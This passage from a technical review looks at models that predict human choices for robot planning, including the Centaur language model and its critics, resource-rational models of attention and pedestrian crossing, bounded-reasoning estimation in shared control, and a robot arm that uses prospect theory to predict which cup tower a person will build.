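To test Centaur on a new cover story, the researchers changed the two-step task. In the version that Centaur was trained on, the participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. The participant then asks one of two aliens for treasure, and the chance of getting any drifts over time. The researchers replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. To test a changed structure, they used a task with three options, whereas Psych-101 has tasks with two options and with more than three. On this task the specialised model, with parameters fitted to a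 two-option task, did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10, so Llama's 0.62 is the more useful comparison.

The logic questions came from a law school admission test, and the researchers had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Centaur improved on Llama but was not very accurate, as its score means it typically gave people's answers a probability of only 19%. Fine-tuning also helped in five of six further experiments, which included moral decisions and economic games. In the sixth, a long sequence of decisions, the improvement could have been due to chance.

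In the main test, Centaur could use a person's earlier responses to adapt to their habits, while each specialised model had one set of parameters for all participants. Binz and colleagues tested how much this mattered in two experiments, choices13k and one on choosing between money now and money later. With the full record of responses, Centaur scored better than the estimated noise ceiling, which is the best score possible for a model that treats each choice separately. Without the person's other responses, it only matched the specialised models and got about halfway to the ceiling. Most of its advantage on gambles came from having access to those responses.

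### Predictions that do not need the task

Xie and Zhu generalise this criticism in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They varied the task information and the choice history separately. Centaur beat the specialised models even when the text contained no task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the choice history was removed. They conclude that Centaur may have learned to rely on patterns in the sequence of responses.

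Such patterns can be enough to predict many choices. The students in the 2015 competition repeated their previous choice about 85% of the time. A rule that assigns a probability of 85% to whatever the person chose last would score 0.42 on such data, without any information about the options.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports a harsher version of the test on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to output the letter J, or deleted everything except the key presses. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the key presses remained. It always did best with the original text, so it uses the context to some extent.

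The instruction to output J is a weaker test than it seems, because the text still showed the participant pressing other keys, and a good forecaster would conclude that this participant was ignoring the instruction. The result with only key presses is more damaging, because Centaur outperformed its competitors with less information than they had. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the *Nature* paper's authors had not responded to questions about these findings before the article was published.

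Some evidence favors Centaur. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine published studies in which programmers read code and did tasks such as predicting its output or rating its readability. Centaur scored 1.63 overall and Llama 1.85 (lower is better), and Centaur was clearly better in seven of the nine studies. Its lead was 0.17 standard deviations. When the researchers removed each programmer's earlier trials and responses, the lead grew to 0.43 because Llama depended on them more. When they removed the code or the task description instead, the lead shrank to 0.13.

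Fine-tuning on psychology experiments thus seems to have made the model better at using a task description, at least compared with Llama. Lehmen and colleagues did not compare it with a specialised model, and part of its lead came from the answer format. Centaur was trained on millions of one-character answers and predicts more of them even when the prompt contains no useful information. Where programmers had to type longer answers, both models scored above 4, which corresponds to a probability of less than 2%. In the three studies that used code patterns known to mislead readers, seeing the code improved Llama's predictions more than Centaur's, and in one of them Llama's predictions were better. This is a weakness for anyone who wants to predict where people will make mistakes.

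### Digit spans and the question of mechanism

*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025) reports tests of Centaur by Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur could reproduce up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Bowers and his colleagues could also prompt it to give reaction times of 1 millisecond.

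Centaur predicts people's answers in Psych-101's digit-span experiment better than a specialised model does. But the network can access every token in its prompt and has no built-in memory limit that would apply to longer lists. A robot that used Centaur to decide how many assembly steps to read out at once might read out more than a person can remember.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues also argue that a model that passed such tests might still give no theoretical insight, because successful prediction does not imply explanation. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add that a theory of cognition has to rule something out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but one could train a model like Centaur on invented data in which they do. Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody had given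 the text versions of the experiments to people. Centaur reads a description of a flashing signal, while the original participants saw the signal and had to react in time.

In 2026 the same group went further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They call a model domain-general only if it performs well on tasks with different structures, and they define a task partly by the procedure the agent follows. Centaur always follows the same procedure: it reads a text about someone in an experiment and predicts how the text continues. An infallible judge, the demon of the title, would therefore find the two experiments identical in each of the 12,720 pairs in Psych-101. The argument depends heavily on that definition, and it would not matter to an engineer who only needs accurate predictions. The paper's more practical point is that Centaur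 can capture only those patterns of behaviour that are preserved when the behaviour is described in words.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the gap between behaviour and mechanism. It gives Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance on the two-step task, but only 0.17 for working as theories of human learning require. Centaur keeps information between a choice and its reward, as people must, but its memory lacks human limits and its network weights don't change as the rewards come in. It also scored zero for vision and movement, which lowered its generality score to 0.37. With mechanism counting for half, the overall score was 0.42. Changing the scoring weights by 30% moved it between 0.32 and 0.51, so the exact score matters little.

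They also ran ordinary language models on the two-step task, using a system that retrieved information about the task's rewards. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51, without training on human choices. But when the researchers removed the current trial's reward from the retrieved information, two models' scores worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, nearly the level of guessing. The researchers also estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling, unlike Binz and colleagues, and advise against a strict comparison. The experiment is weak evidence that an ordinary model can replace Centaur.

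Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition. Their best answer to the criticism that it explains nothing comes from an existing experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a candidate rule in which people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. On a standard measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

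The researchers then applied scientific regret minimisation, with Centaur as the powerful network. They looked at the ten choices where it most outperformed the rule and noticed that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies reduced the misfit to 71.7. The resulting model is a short, readable equation that fits as well as Centaur. The researchers came up with the explanation themselves, but they used Centaur to find the choices to examine. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train such a network from scratch.

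### Language models that expect people to be rational

A robotics team might prefer a general-purpose language model, which needs no fine-tuning and can also discuss everyday settings such as kitchens. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested five such models from 2024 on 9,831 problems from choices13k. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the option with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule.

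GPT-4o's typical error was about 40 percentage points, compared with 9 for BEAST-GB on similar problems. Part of that gap is because the researchers took a single yes-or-no prediction for each problem. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but still inaccurate, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to people's choices.

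The models did much better at inferring people's preferences from their choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues used 47 cases in which someone picks one set of objects over others and an observer infers what that person likes. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. People also tend to assume, mistakenly, that others choose rationally, so a model that makes the same assumption reproduces their conclusions. Such a model could therefore be more useful to a robot for predicting what onlookers will infer from its actions than for predicting whether they will take a risk.

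More recent models may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. The larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. These were the models' own answers, not predictions about people, but they suggest that a newer model will not predict every kind of human error equally well.

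### Language models in a robot's planner

Roboticists had begun to use language models as forward models of people before Centaur. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) described situations in text and asked a model how a person would respond. GPT-3.5 predicted how much people would trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail, with an average error of 0.158, compared with 0.159 for a model made for that dataset. It also predicted fairly well whether people would find a robot's action socially appropriate, but it underestimated how much they disagreed with each other. A robot that relied on these predictions could be too confident that everyone would accept an action such as vacuuming around them.

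Zhang and Soh then put the language model inside a robot's planner and tested it with 65 participants in a utensil-passing task. The plan reduced excessive trust in the robot and did better than a short-sighted plan. But some participants based their trust on the objects' physical properties, which the model had left out. The language models also made spatial and numerical mistakes, and were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Zhang and Soh suggest using them to predict what a person will do at the level of tasks, with separate models for geometry and motion.

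In *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models* (2025), Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues asked language and vision models whether a robot should start an interaction in 84 situations. The models could handle cases with a clear right answer but had trouble when the robot had to weigh its own task against what the person was doing. In a companion paper, *Plan-and-Act using Large Language Models for Interactive Agreement* (2025), the same researchers reached success rates of up to 90% in four scenarios. To get the timing right, they also had to ask the language model when the robot should next consult it.

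### From key presses to moving hands

Centaur was not trained on continuous movement, such as that of a person's hand between consultations of the model, because Binz and colleagues included only experiments that they could put into text without losing much information. Participants in these experiments usually press one of a few labelled keys, whereas someone reaching across a counter can continuously vary the path and speed of their hand. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that including only such experiments biases the dataset, and they want to add other kinds of data.

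Writing the movement out as text quickly becomes impractical. Psych-101 uses about 24 tokens per choice, and its longest texts have roughly 32,768 tokens. If a robot recorded the position of a hand 30 times a second, at 24 tokens per position, the record would reach that length in about 45 seconds.

Speed is another problem. At four bits each, Centaur's 70 billion weights take up about 35 gigabytes, and ordinary text generation reads all of them for every token. This takes at least 17 milliseconds on an A100, the type of processor Binz and colleagues used for training. Writing a predicted position in 24 tokens would therefore take at least 0.4 seconds, during which a hand moving at one metre per second travels 40 centimetres. Choosing between a few labelled goals, such as tea and coffee, needs only one token, so Centaur could help predict what the person wants while a faster model predicts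 the path of the hand. Binz and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version, Minitaur, which needs far less hardware but is less reliable on new kinds of experiment.

People take longer over choices that Centaur predicts with less certainty. Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this uncertainty is calculated from the predicted choices and so adds no independent evidence about how people think. A robot could still use it to predict when a person will pause before a difficult decision.

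### Predicting the next choice or simulating a person

All the scores in the table come from predicting one response at a time, with the person's real earlier responses in the text. A robot that watches someone and updates its forecast after every action also predicts this way, so a habit of repeating choices is useful evidence for it, whether or not it counts as a shortcut.

A robot that plans several steps ahead has to simulate the person by predicting their next action, adding that prediction to the record as if it had happened, and continuing from there. Errors can build up along the way, even if the model predicts single steps well. For example, the rule that people repeat their last choice 85% of the time would, when run on its own predictions, simulate someone who has long runs of tea and long runs of coffee but drinks equal amounts of both overall, even if the real person hates coffee.

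Binz and colleagues tested Centaur in this way on three tasks. On a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. On the two-step task, its simulated participants showed the same mixture of strategies as real ones, with some planning ahead and others mostly repeating choices that had been rewarded. In a game about predicting others, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, a pattern also found in the original human study. A model that merely continued sequences would do worse. But Psych-101 includes the slot-machine and two-step tasks, so a robotics team can't tell from these results what would happen in an unfamiliar setting.

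Simulations with general-purpose models give further reason for caution. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people in a test of programs that learn a user's preferred writing style. They found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept GPT-4o from simulating the people accurately. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated behaviour changes with the persona in the prompt, the phrasing, the order of the options and the answer format. So a simulated person who refuses a robot's help might accept it if the prompt listed "yes" first.

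A team could also use Centaur offline, as Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST, to generate simulated choices and pretrain a small, fast network on them. This would help little with gambles, because without a person's earlier answers Centaur predicts choices about as well as a specialised model that needs far less computation. It makes more sense for tasks that are easy to describe in words but have no established equation, provided the team checks the simulated choices against those of a few dozen real people.

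## Choosing a snack with limited attention

The accuracy of BEAST and Centaur depends on records of what people have chosen. Engineers can also take the resource-rational approach, in which they start from people's limits, such as how much someone can look at in a second, and calculate the best way to choose within those limits. Its supporters hope it will cover situations for which no records exist.

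An agent that took expected utility literally might never act, because it would still be working out every possible outcome and its probability. Researchers in artificial intelligence responded with bounded optimality, a standard that judges the method of choosing rather than the choice. The best method is the one whose result has the highest value after subtracting a penalty for the thinking required. Ho and Griffiths present resource rationality as the same standard applied to human minds. They expect it to generalise as widely as expected utility theory does, because people are still maximising something, though in how they choose rather than in each choice.

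Their main example, *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021), reanalysed two experiments on where people look when choosing a snack. One experiment offered two snacks at a time and the other offered three. Participants rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10. They then made 100 choices among snacks they had rated positively, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 50 times a second.

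### Looking as a sequence of decisions

In the model, people don't know exactly how much they would enjoy each snack, even a familiar one, and have to work it out from memory and imagination. Every tenth of a second spent looking at a snack gives them one noisy sample of its value. They combine the sample x with what they already believe:

new estimate = (λ × old estimate + x / σ²) / (λ + 1/σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and λ is the precision of the old estimate (one divided by its variance). Each sample raises the precision by 1/σ², so later samples move the estimate less. Beliefs about the other snacks don't change. Every sample carries a small penalty, and moving the eyes to a different snack adds a further penalty.

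This is a meta-level Markov decision process, meaning a Markov decision process whose steps are mental. The state is the person's current estimate and precision for each snack, plus the snack they looked at last. The actions are to look at one of the snacks or to stop and choose. Each look carries a penalty (a negative reward), and stopping gives a reward equal to the estimated value of the best snack. The value of a look is the improvement it is expected to bring to the final choice, minus the penalties for that look and any that follow. The best policy always takes the most valuable look and stops when no look has a positive value.

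The model fitted people best with a cost of 0.0037 per sample, a further cost of 0.01 for switching, and σ = 2.6. All three are in units of the standard deviation of the snacks' values, so the noise in a single sample is much larger than the typical difference between snacks. Suppose someone has taken three samples each of almonds, biscuits and crisps, and is still looking at the almonds. They estimate the snacks' values at 0.5, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is the value they expected of any snack before sampling. Another sample would typically shift an estimate by about 0.25. The sums for taking one more sample and then choosing are as follows.

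| Look at | Estimate | Chance of changing the choice | Value of the look | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almonds | 0.5 | 35% | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.055 |
| Biscuits | 0.4 | 35% | 0.059 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Crisps | 0.0 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.014 | −0.011 |

Another look at the almonds has a 35% chance of lowering their estimated value below that of the biscuits. Switching to the biscuits would then gain 0.17 on average, so the look is worth 35% of 0.17, or 0.059. The person should therefore keep looking at the almonds and ignore the crisps. If the person had not yet looked at the crisps, greater uncertainty about them would raise the value of looking at them to 0.013, which is about the threshold at which a look is worthwhile. If the almonds' estimate were 1.0, another look at them would be worth less than 0.001, so the person should stop looking and eat.

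The full model also counts what later looks could add. With three snacks, this problem is too large to solve exactly, so Callaway and colleagues approximated the solution. On a simpler version with a known answer, the approximation earned at least 92% of the best possible reward. They also assumed that people are noisily rational about where to look, with a β of 364. β is large because the values are so small. In the example, staying with the almonds beats moving to the biscuits by only 0.01, but with this β the modelled person stays about 37 times as often as they move.

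### Where people looked

People tended to look next at the snack they had looked at the least, as the model predicts, because they were most uncertain about it. With three snacks, they also spent more time looking at the ones they had rated highly. At the start of a trial, they looked at the worst snack about as often as expected by chance, but they soon looked at it less often. This fits the idea that people's developing estimates guide where they look, because early estimates carry little information about which snack is worst. After looking at two of the three snacks, people were more likely to return to the first instead of looking at the third if they had rated the first highly.

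The model also reproduced several patterns in how long people looked at a snack before looking away. People's looks were longer with two snacks than with three, and they grew longer during a trial, except for the last look, which ended early when the person chose.

The model predicted other behavior less well. With two snacks, it too often predicted a choice after a single look, whereas people usually look at both. With three, the first two looks it predicted were too short, and it overestimated how long people take over hard choices. It also predicted that people choose faster when all the snacks are good. These data gave no strong evidence of that effect, although other experiments have found it. A rival model matched some of the gaze patterns better, but it drew its looks from the recorded data instead of predicting them.

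### Biases that follow from limits

In the model, people concentrate on the two best snacks because looking at a snack is useful only if it might change the choice, and a snack in third place rarely overtakes the leader. The model has no rule that produces this directly, whereas BEAST contains four separate ways of imagining outcomes, included because they fitted the data. If a bias follows from a limit, an engineer can work out what will happen when the situation changes, say from two options to three, without waiting for someone to discover a new bias.

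Falk Lieder and colleagues gave another example in 2018, in work that Ho and Griffiths summarise. People give extreme outcomes too much attention when they imagine what might happen, but this can be a good way to use a small number of imagined outcomes. Suppose letting a robot arm pour someone's tea is worth 1 when all goes well, but there is a 1% chance of a scald worth −150. The average is −0.51, so the person should decline. If they imagine three outcomes at their true frequencies, they will miss the scald 97% of the time and accept. The rest of the time, their estimate will be about −49 or lower. The typical error in their estimates is 8.7.

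If they instead imagine the scald half the time and scale its weight down to match, each imagined scald counts as −3 and each safe cup as 1.98. The average is still −0.51, but the typical error with three imagined outcomes falls to 1.4. This arithmetic assumes the person can compute the weights exactly. Lieder and colleagues studied a strategy that accepts some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less.

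A theorist who can choose the costs and limits can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In 1965, Obermayer and Muckler noticed the same problem with control systems. The snack model can be criticised on these grounds because one of its five parameters allows for people expecting snacks to be worse than they are. Looking at a snack then tends to raise a person's estimate of its value, which helps explain why people favour the one they looked at last.

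The best reply is that the parameters could not fit everything, so the model can be wrong. Callaway and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to the even-numbered trials from both experiments and tested it on the odd-numbered ones. With people's expectations set as low as possible, the model reproduced the preference for the last snack when there were two, but made it far too strong when there were three. Expectations set a little over halfway towards accurate ones fitted best overall, but still left the preference too weak with two snacks. It would be a harder test to measure the costs with two snacks alone and then predict the choices among three.

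### Crossing a road with noisy vision

For car designers, the equivalent of a snack choice is a pedestrian deciding whether to step into the road. Wang's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, derives these decisions from the limits of human eyesight. The data came from 20 people in virtual reality, who pressed a button when they felt safe to cross in front of a car. The car approached at about 25 or 50 km/h and either kept its speed or braked to a stop.

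People crossed more readily when the car would take longer to reach them. For the same time gap, they also seemed more willing to cross in front of a faster car, though with so few participants the difference in crossing rates fell just short of statistical significance. Other experiments have also found this effect of speed, and researchers have usually attributed it to a bias in judging arrival times. When the car was braking close by, people crossed sooner if it had started out slowly or was going to stop further away.

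Wang's simulated pedestrian judges the car's distance from its angle below the horizon, with random error in the angle. When this error is small, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the resulting error in distance. The pedestrian combines successive glimpses with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. It learns when to cross through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 20 for crossing safely, −20 for a collision, and a small penalty for waiting.

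Wang also added looming aversion to some versions. This is a dislike of objects rapidly growing larger in view, and it lowers the reward for crossing as the car gets closer in time. The table compares the four versions. AIC measures misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. The last column is the average error in predicted crossing times.

| Simulated pedestrian | AIC | Error (seconds) |
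|---|---|---|
| Perfect vision | 2578 | 2.90 |
| Looming aversion only | 1227 | 0.94 |
| Noisy vision only | 1215 | 1.30 |
| Both | 1146 | 0.34 |

The pedestrian with perfect vision crossed at once whenever there was time. Looming aversion alone made the pedestrian more cautious about short gaps, but it still treated fast and slow cars alike when they kept their speed. Adding noisy vision made it more willing to cross in front of faster cars, which suggests that this supposed bias may be a sensible policy given the limits of human vision. Only the version with both features reproduced all four patterns. Earlier models, including one based on evidence accumulation, had not reproduced all four together.

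The objection about free choices is stronger here. Noisy vision is a limit, but looming aversion is a preference that Wang added to the reward. Wang also adjusted the basic rewards by hand until the pedestrian with perfect vision behaved reasonably, though the results were stable around those values in a later check. The full version fits two parameters to each person from only 14 button presses.

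Wang gave the learning program the amount of visual noise and the strength of looming aversion as inputs, so one round of training covered a range of pedestrians. A team can then fit the model to a new person by searching over these two numbers, without retraining it. Later chapters add the effort of walking and a driver who learns at the same time as the pedestrian.

Wang intends these models mainly for testing automated cars in simulation, not for predictions on the road. The thesis includes a study that tunes a car's braking, but that study uses a different pedestrian model, so it does not show that this one improves a controller. Wang also accepts that some crossing behaviour comes from habit or social convention and may not need an explanation in terms of optimal choice.

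### Estimating how deeply a partner reasons

A robot that shares control with a person has to estimate that person's limits during the task, because it can't wait for laboratory measurements. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) estimate one such limit, the number of steps of "I think that the robot thinks" the person goes through.

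Before the task, the researchers compute a set of possible partners for the robot. A level-1 person ignores the robot and acts as if alone. The researchers work out the robot's best response to that person, then the response of a level-2 person who expects the robot to act that way, and so on up to level 5. Unlike the snack model, this method lists the possible limits without deriving them from the effort of thinking, so it doesn't explain why someone would stop at level 2.

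During the task, the robot simulates all five partners from the current position every fraction of a second and compares their predicted movements with what happened. It adds up each partner's errors and converts the totals into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the noisily rational model. In one of the two test tasks, each extra unit of error divided a partner's odds by about 3.3. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each partner by its probability.

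All tests of the method were in simulation. In a task of steadying an unstable system, the KL divergence between the estimated and true mix of levels fell from more than 0.4 to between 0.002 and 0.042 within eight seconds. The robot's total cost was 112, compared with 188 when it used its stored response to the most likely level and 155 when it averaged its stored responses. However, the simulated person worked 4% to 8% harder than with the alternatives because the robot did much less, a trade-off users may not want.

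The estimates were less accurate on a simulated two-jointed arm, where the person pushed the end and the robot drove the joints. After a minute, the divergence was still between 0.16 and 0.48.

The simulated people all followed policies from the same bank of five that the robot used to recognise them. A real person may match none of these policies, but the method would still divide all its probability among them. In these tests, the method also weighted old and new evidence equally, so it would be slow to detect that someone was getting tired. The robot was also given the person's goal throughout.

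### Inferring wants and limits together

Inferring a person's goal is harder when their limits are also unknown, because either can explain a poor choice. The inverse models described by Jarrett and colleagues could infer limits such as how flexibly people decide and how well they tolerate surprise. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gave a practical method that treats the limit as the number of thinking steps a person takes.

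A maze with an orange star and a blue star illustrates the problem. A person goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the person goes to the blue one. The noisily rational model can't explain this change, because in that model the chance of an action depends on the action's true value, not on how hard that value is to discover.

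Suppose that people pick the best star they can find 90% of the time, and that the robot starts with equal probabilities for either taste and for shallow or deep search. An orange-lover who searches shallowly would make both choices with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an orange-lover who searches deeply, and also 0.09 for a blue-lover of either kind. The robot then assigns a probability of 83% to the person preferring orange, and 83% to the person searching shallowly. A robot that assumed everyone searches deeply would still assign 50% to each taste. The robot that considers both search depths can also offer useful help, such as a hint about which way to turn.

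Jacob and colleagues extend this to many possible budgets:

P(action) = sum over budgets of P(budget for this person) × P(action given the rewards and that budget)

Testing every budget would be slow if the computer had to run a separate search for each one. The method therefore uses algorithms that can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search that looks 20 moves ahead completes all the shallower searches on the way, so testing every budget up to 20 takes no longer than testing 20 alone.

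In mazes with artificial agents, the method predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for the noisily rational model. Jacob and colleagues generated those agents with their own model, so this result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. The method recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, which is discouraging for a robot that mainly needs to know what people want.

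The gains with real people were small. In one game, a player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the noisily rational version. When they grouped games by difficulty, it did slightly worse than that version, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an existing method that adjusts how players explore possible moves, and 42.1% for a network that imitates players without any search.

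The budgets were more informative. They were larger for stronger chess players and for players who faced stronger opponents or had more time. In the colour game, the weakest pairs seemed to use words only literally, while better pairs sometimes considered how the listener would understand them. A tutoring system could use such estimates even if they barely improve its predictions. But in the chess experiment, everyone was assumed to want to win, and the value of positions was learned beforehand. A household robot would have to infer rewards and budgets together for people with unknown private goals, which these experiments did not test.

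The newer studies don't close that gap. Wang fitted one preference, looming aversion, and one limit, visual noise, but assumed that everyone wanted to cross safely and without delay. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues gave the robot the person's goal from the start. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose not inferring people's actual goals, citing arguments that goals change and that behaviour cannot identify them. Their AI system would instead try to keep many possible goals within people's reach. It measures this by squaring the probability that a person would achieve each goal, adding up the squares and taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

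If someone can reliably get any of four drinks, the measure is 2 bits. If they would find two of the drinks only half the time, it falls to 1.3 bits. A robot could restore the difference by labelling the cupboards. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. It still requires a forward model of how people pursue each goal, and a robot that overestimated how well someone searches would count drinks as available that the person would never find.

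## A robot arm that expects people to avoid risk

Prospect theory comes from choices between gambles on paper, so it might not help a robot work beside someone. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) put the theory into a robot arm's planner and had people build towers of cups with the robot.

The researchers wanted to correct a fault in the noisily rational model, which allows for mistakes but always makes the best option the most likely choice. As they point out in a post for the Stanford AI Lab, no value of β can reproduce a case where most people choose an option with a lower average reward.

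For each action open to the person, their planner lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities and rewards. It uses prospect theory's two curves to estimate how valuable each action seems to the person, then uses the noisily rational formula to turn these values into the probability that the person will choose each action. The robot then chooses the movement with the highest expected reward given those predictions. An engineer whose planner already uses the noisily rational model therefore has to change only how it values the person's options, which adds five parameters to the existing β.

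### Stopping at a yellow light

Before using the arm, Kwon and colleagues surveyed 30 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about whether to accelerate or stop at a yellow light. The respondents imagined returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket, and if they stopped, they would pay a late fee. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Some questions included this percentage, others included results for earlier cars (19 red lights for 380 cars, for example), and others included no figure. People had either 8 seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

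Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating was the better choice on average. The paper's opening example is a driver who instead speeds up to make the light. Prospect theory can describe either driver, so the researchers needed the survey to find out which one to expect.

The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of the KL divergence between predicted and actual choices, so lower is better. The prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 (a divergence of about 0.003) and the noisily rational model −3.3 (about 0.037). If people were split evenly between stopping and accelerating, those would be errors of about 4 and 14 percentage points. The prospect-theory model's whole advantage came from the questions with a 5% chance of red. At 95%, where most people made the better choice, the two models did about equally well. People chose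 the better option 93% of the time when the expected rewards were far apart, so a robot seems to need the prospect-theory model mainly when the rewards are close.

Standard prospect theory parameters would have predicted the direction of this result. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found that the median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain, although the average loss is only $5. On their estimates, a 5% chance of a $500 ticket is as bad as a sure loss of about $41. Someone would therefore stop and accept a $30 late fee, even though accelerating would cost them only $25 on average. But nobody in the survey was driving, and most people chose to stop even when they had no information about the odds. Some may have given the answer they learned for their driving test.

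### Two towers

In the main experiments, a person and a robot arm with seven joints had five cups on the table between them. They could build a stable tower, which never fell and paid 20 points, or an unstable one, which took less work and paid 105 points but fell 80% of the time. A fallen tower paid nothing. The unstable tower was therefore worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower. The noisily rational model gives

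P(stable) = exp(20β) / (exp(20β) + exp(21β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β))

This is 27% when β is 1 and 47% when β is 0.1, and it never exceeds 50%.

Kwon and colleagues first asked 50 people online which tower they would build. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, people in preliminary studies preferred the stable tower 84% of the time. The logarithm of the divergence between predicted and actual choices was −8.7 for the prospect-theory model and −1.3 for the noisily rational one. Predicting 50% instead of 84% would score about −1.4, so the noisily rational model fit the choices about as well as it could.

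The score of −8.7 is less impressive than it looks. Each condition yields only one number, the share of people who chose an option, and the researchers apparently scored the models on the same answers they had used to fit them. A model with six parameters can match one percentage almost exactly even if its theory is wrong. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the danger of overfitting when data are scarce, but their significance tests don't address it. The tests seem to compare 30 sets of parameters drawn by the fitting program rather than individual people, since the test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom. Drawing more sets would make the result look more significant even with no new participants.

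The researchers recruited ten people from Stanford for the laboratory test, six of whom had worked with this robot before. Each person practised building towers ten times, then built one tower with each version of the robot. The participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, presumably 15 out of 20. The robot with the noisily rational model first reached for the cup that the unstable tower needed, which was often the cup the person wanted. It then had to back off and plan a new movement.

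With the prospect-theory model, the teams finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues used as an indicator of safety. The t statistics, which compare the average difference with its uncertainty, were 2.89 for time and 2.24 for distance. They reported both results as significant, but with ten people the threshold for an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level is 2.26, so the distance result just misses it. People also rated this robot as more efficient and slightly preferred working with it.

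This is decent evidence that predicting the right tower helps, but weak evidence that a robot needs prospect theory to predict it. A robot using the simple rule that people build the stable tower would have reached for the same cups. The theory's extra parameters would be justified if the payoffs changed and the robot had to predict a choice it had never seen, but the laboratory test didn't include such a change.

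### What the textbook parameters predict

An engineer without data might use Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains, 0.88 for the value curve and 0.61 for the weighting curve. The stable tower then has a value of 20^0.88, or 14.0. The unstable tower's prize has a value of 105^0.88, or 60.1, and its 20% chance of standing gets a weight of 0.26, so the tower's value is 0.26 × 60.1, or about 15.7. With these textbook estimates, prospect theory wrongly ranks the unstable tower higher.

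| Assumptions | Stable tower | Unstable tower |
|---|---|---|
| Points at face value, true probabilities | 20 | 21 |
| Textbook value curve and textbook weights | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| Textbook value curve, true probabilities | 14.0 | 12.0 |

It would even have made the robot slightly worse. With β = 1, the textbook parameters predict that 15% of people will build the stable tower, compared with 27% for the noisily rational model.

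The value curve makes 105 points seem less than 5.25 times as good as 20, which favours the stable tower. The weighting curve inflates the 20% chance of success, which favours the unstable tower and slightly outweighs the first effect. Removing the inflation, as in the last row, reverses the prediction, and a β of about 0.56 then gives 75% for the stable tower. Keeping the inflation but lowering the exponent for value below 0.81 also reverses the prediction. One percentage isn't enough to determine which adjustment is correct. The theory supplied the form of the equation, but the parameters had to be fitted to data from people who had faced this choice.

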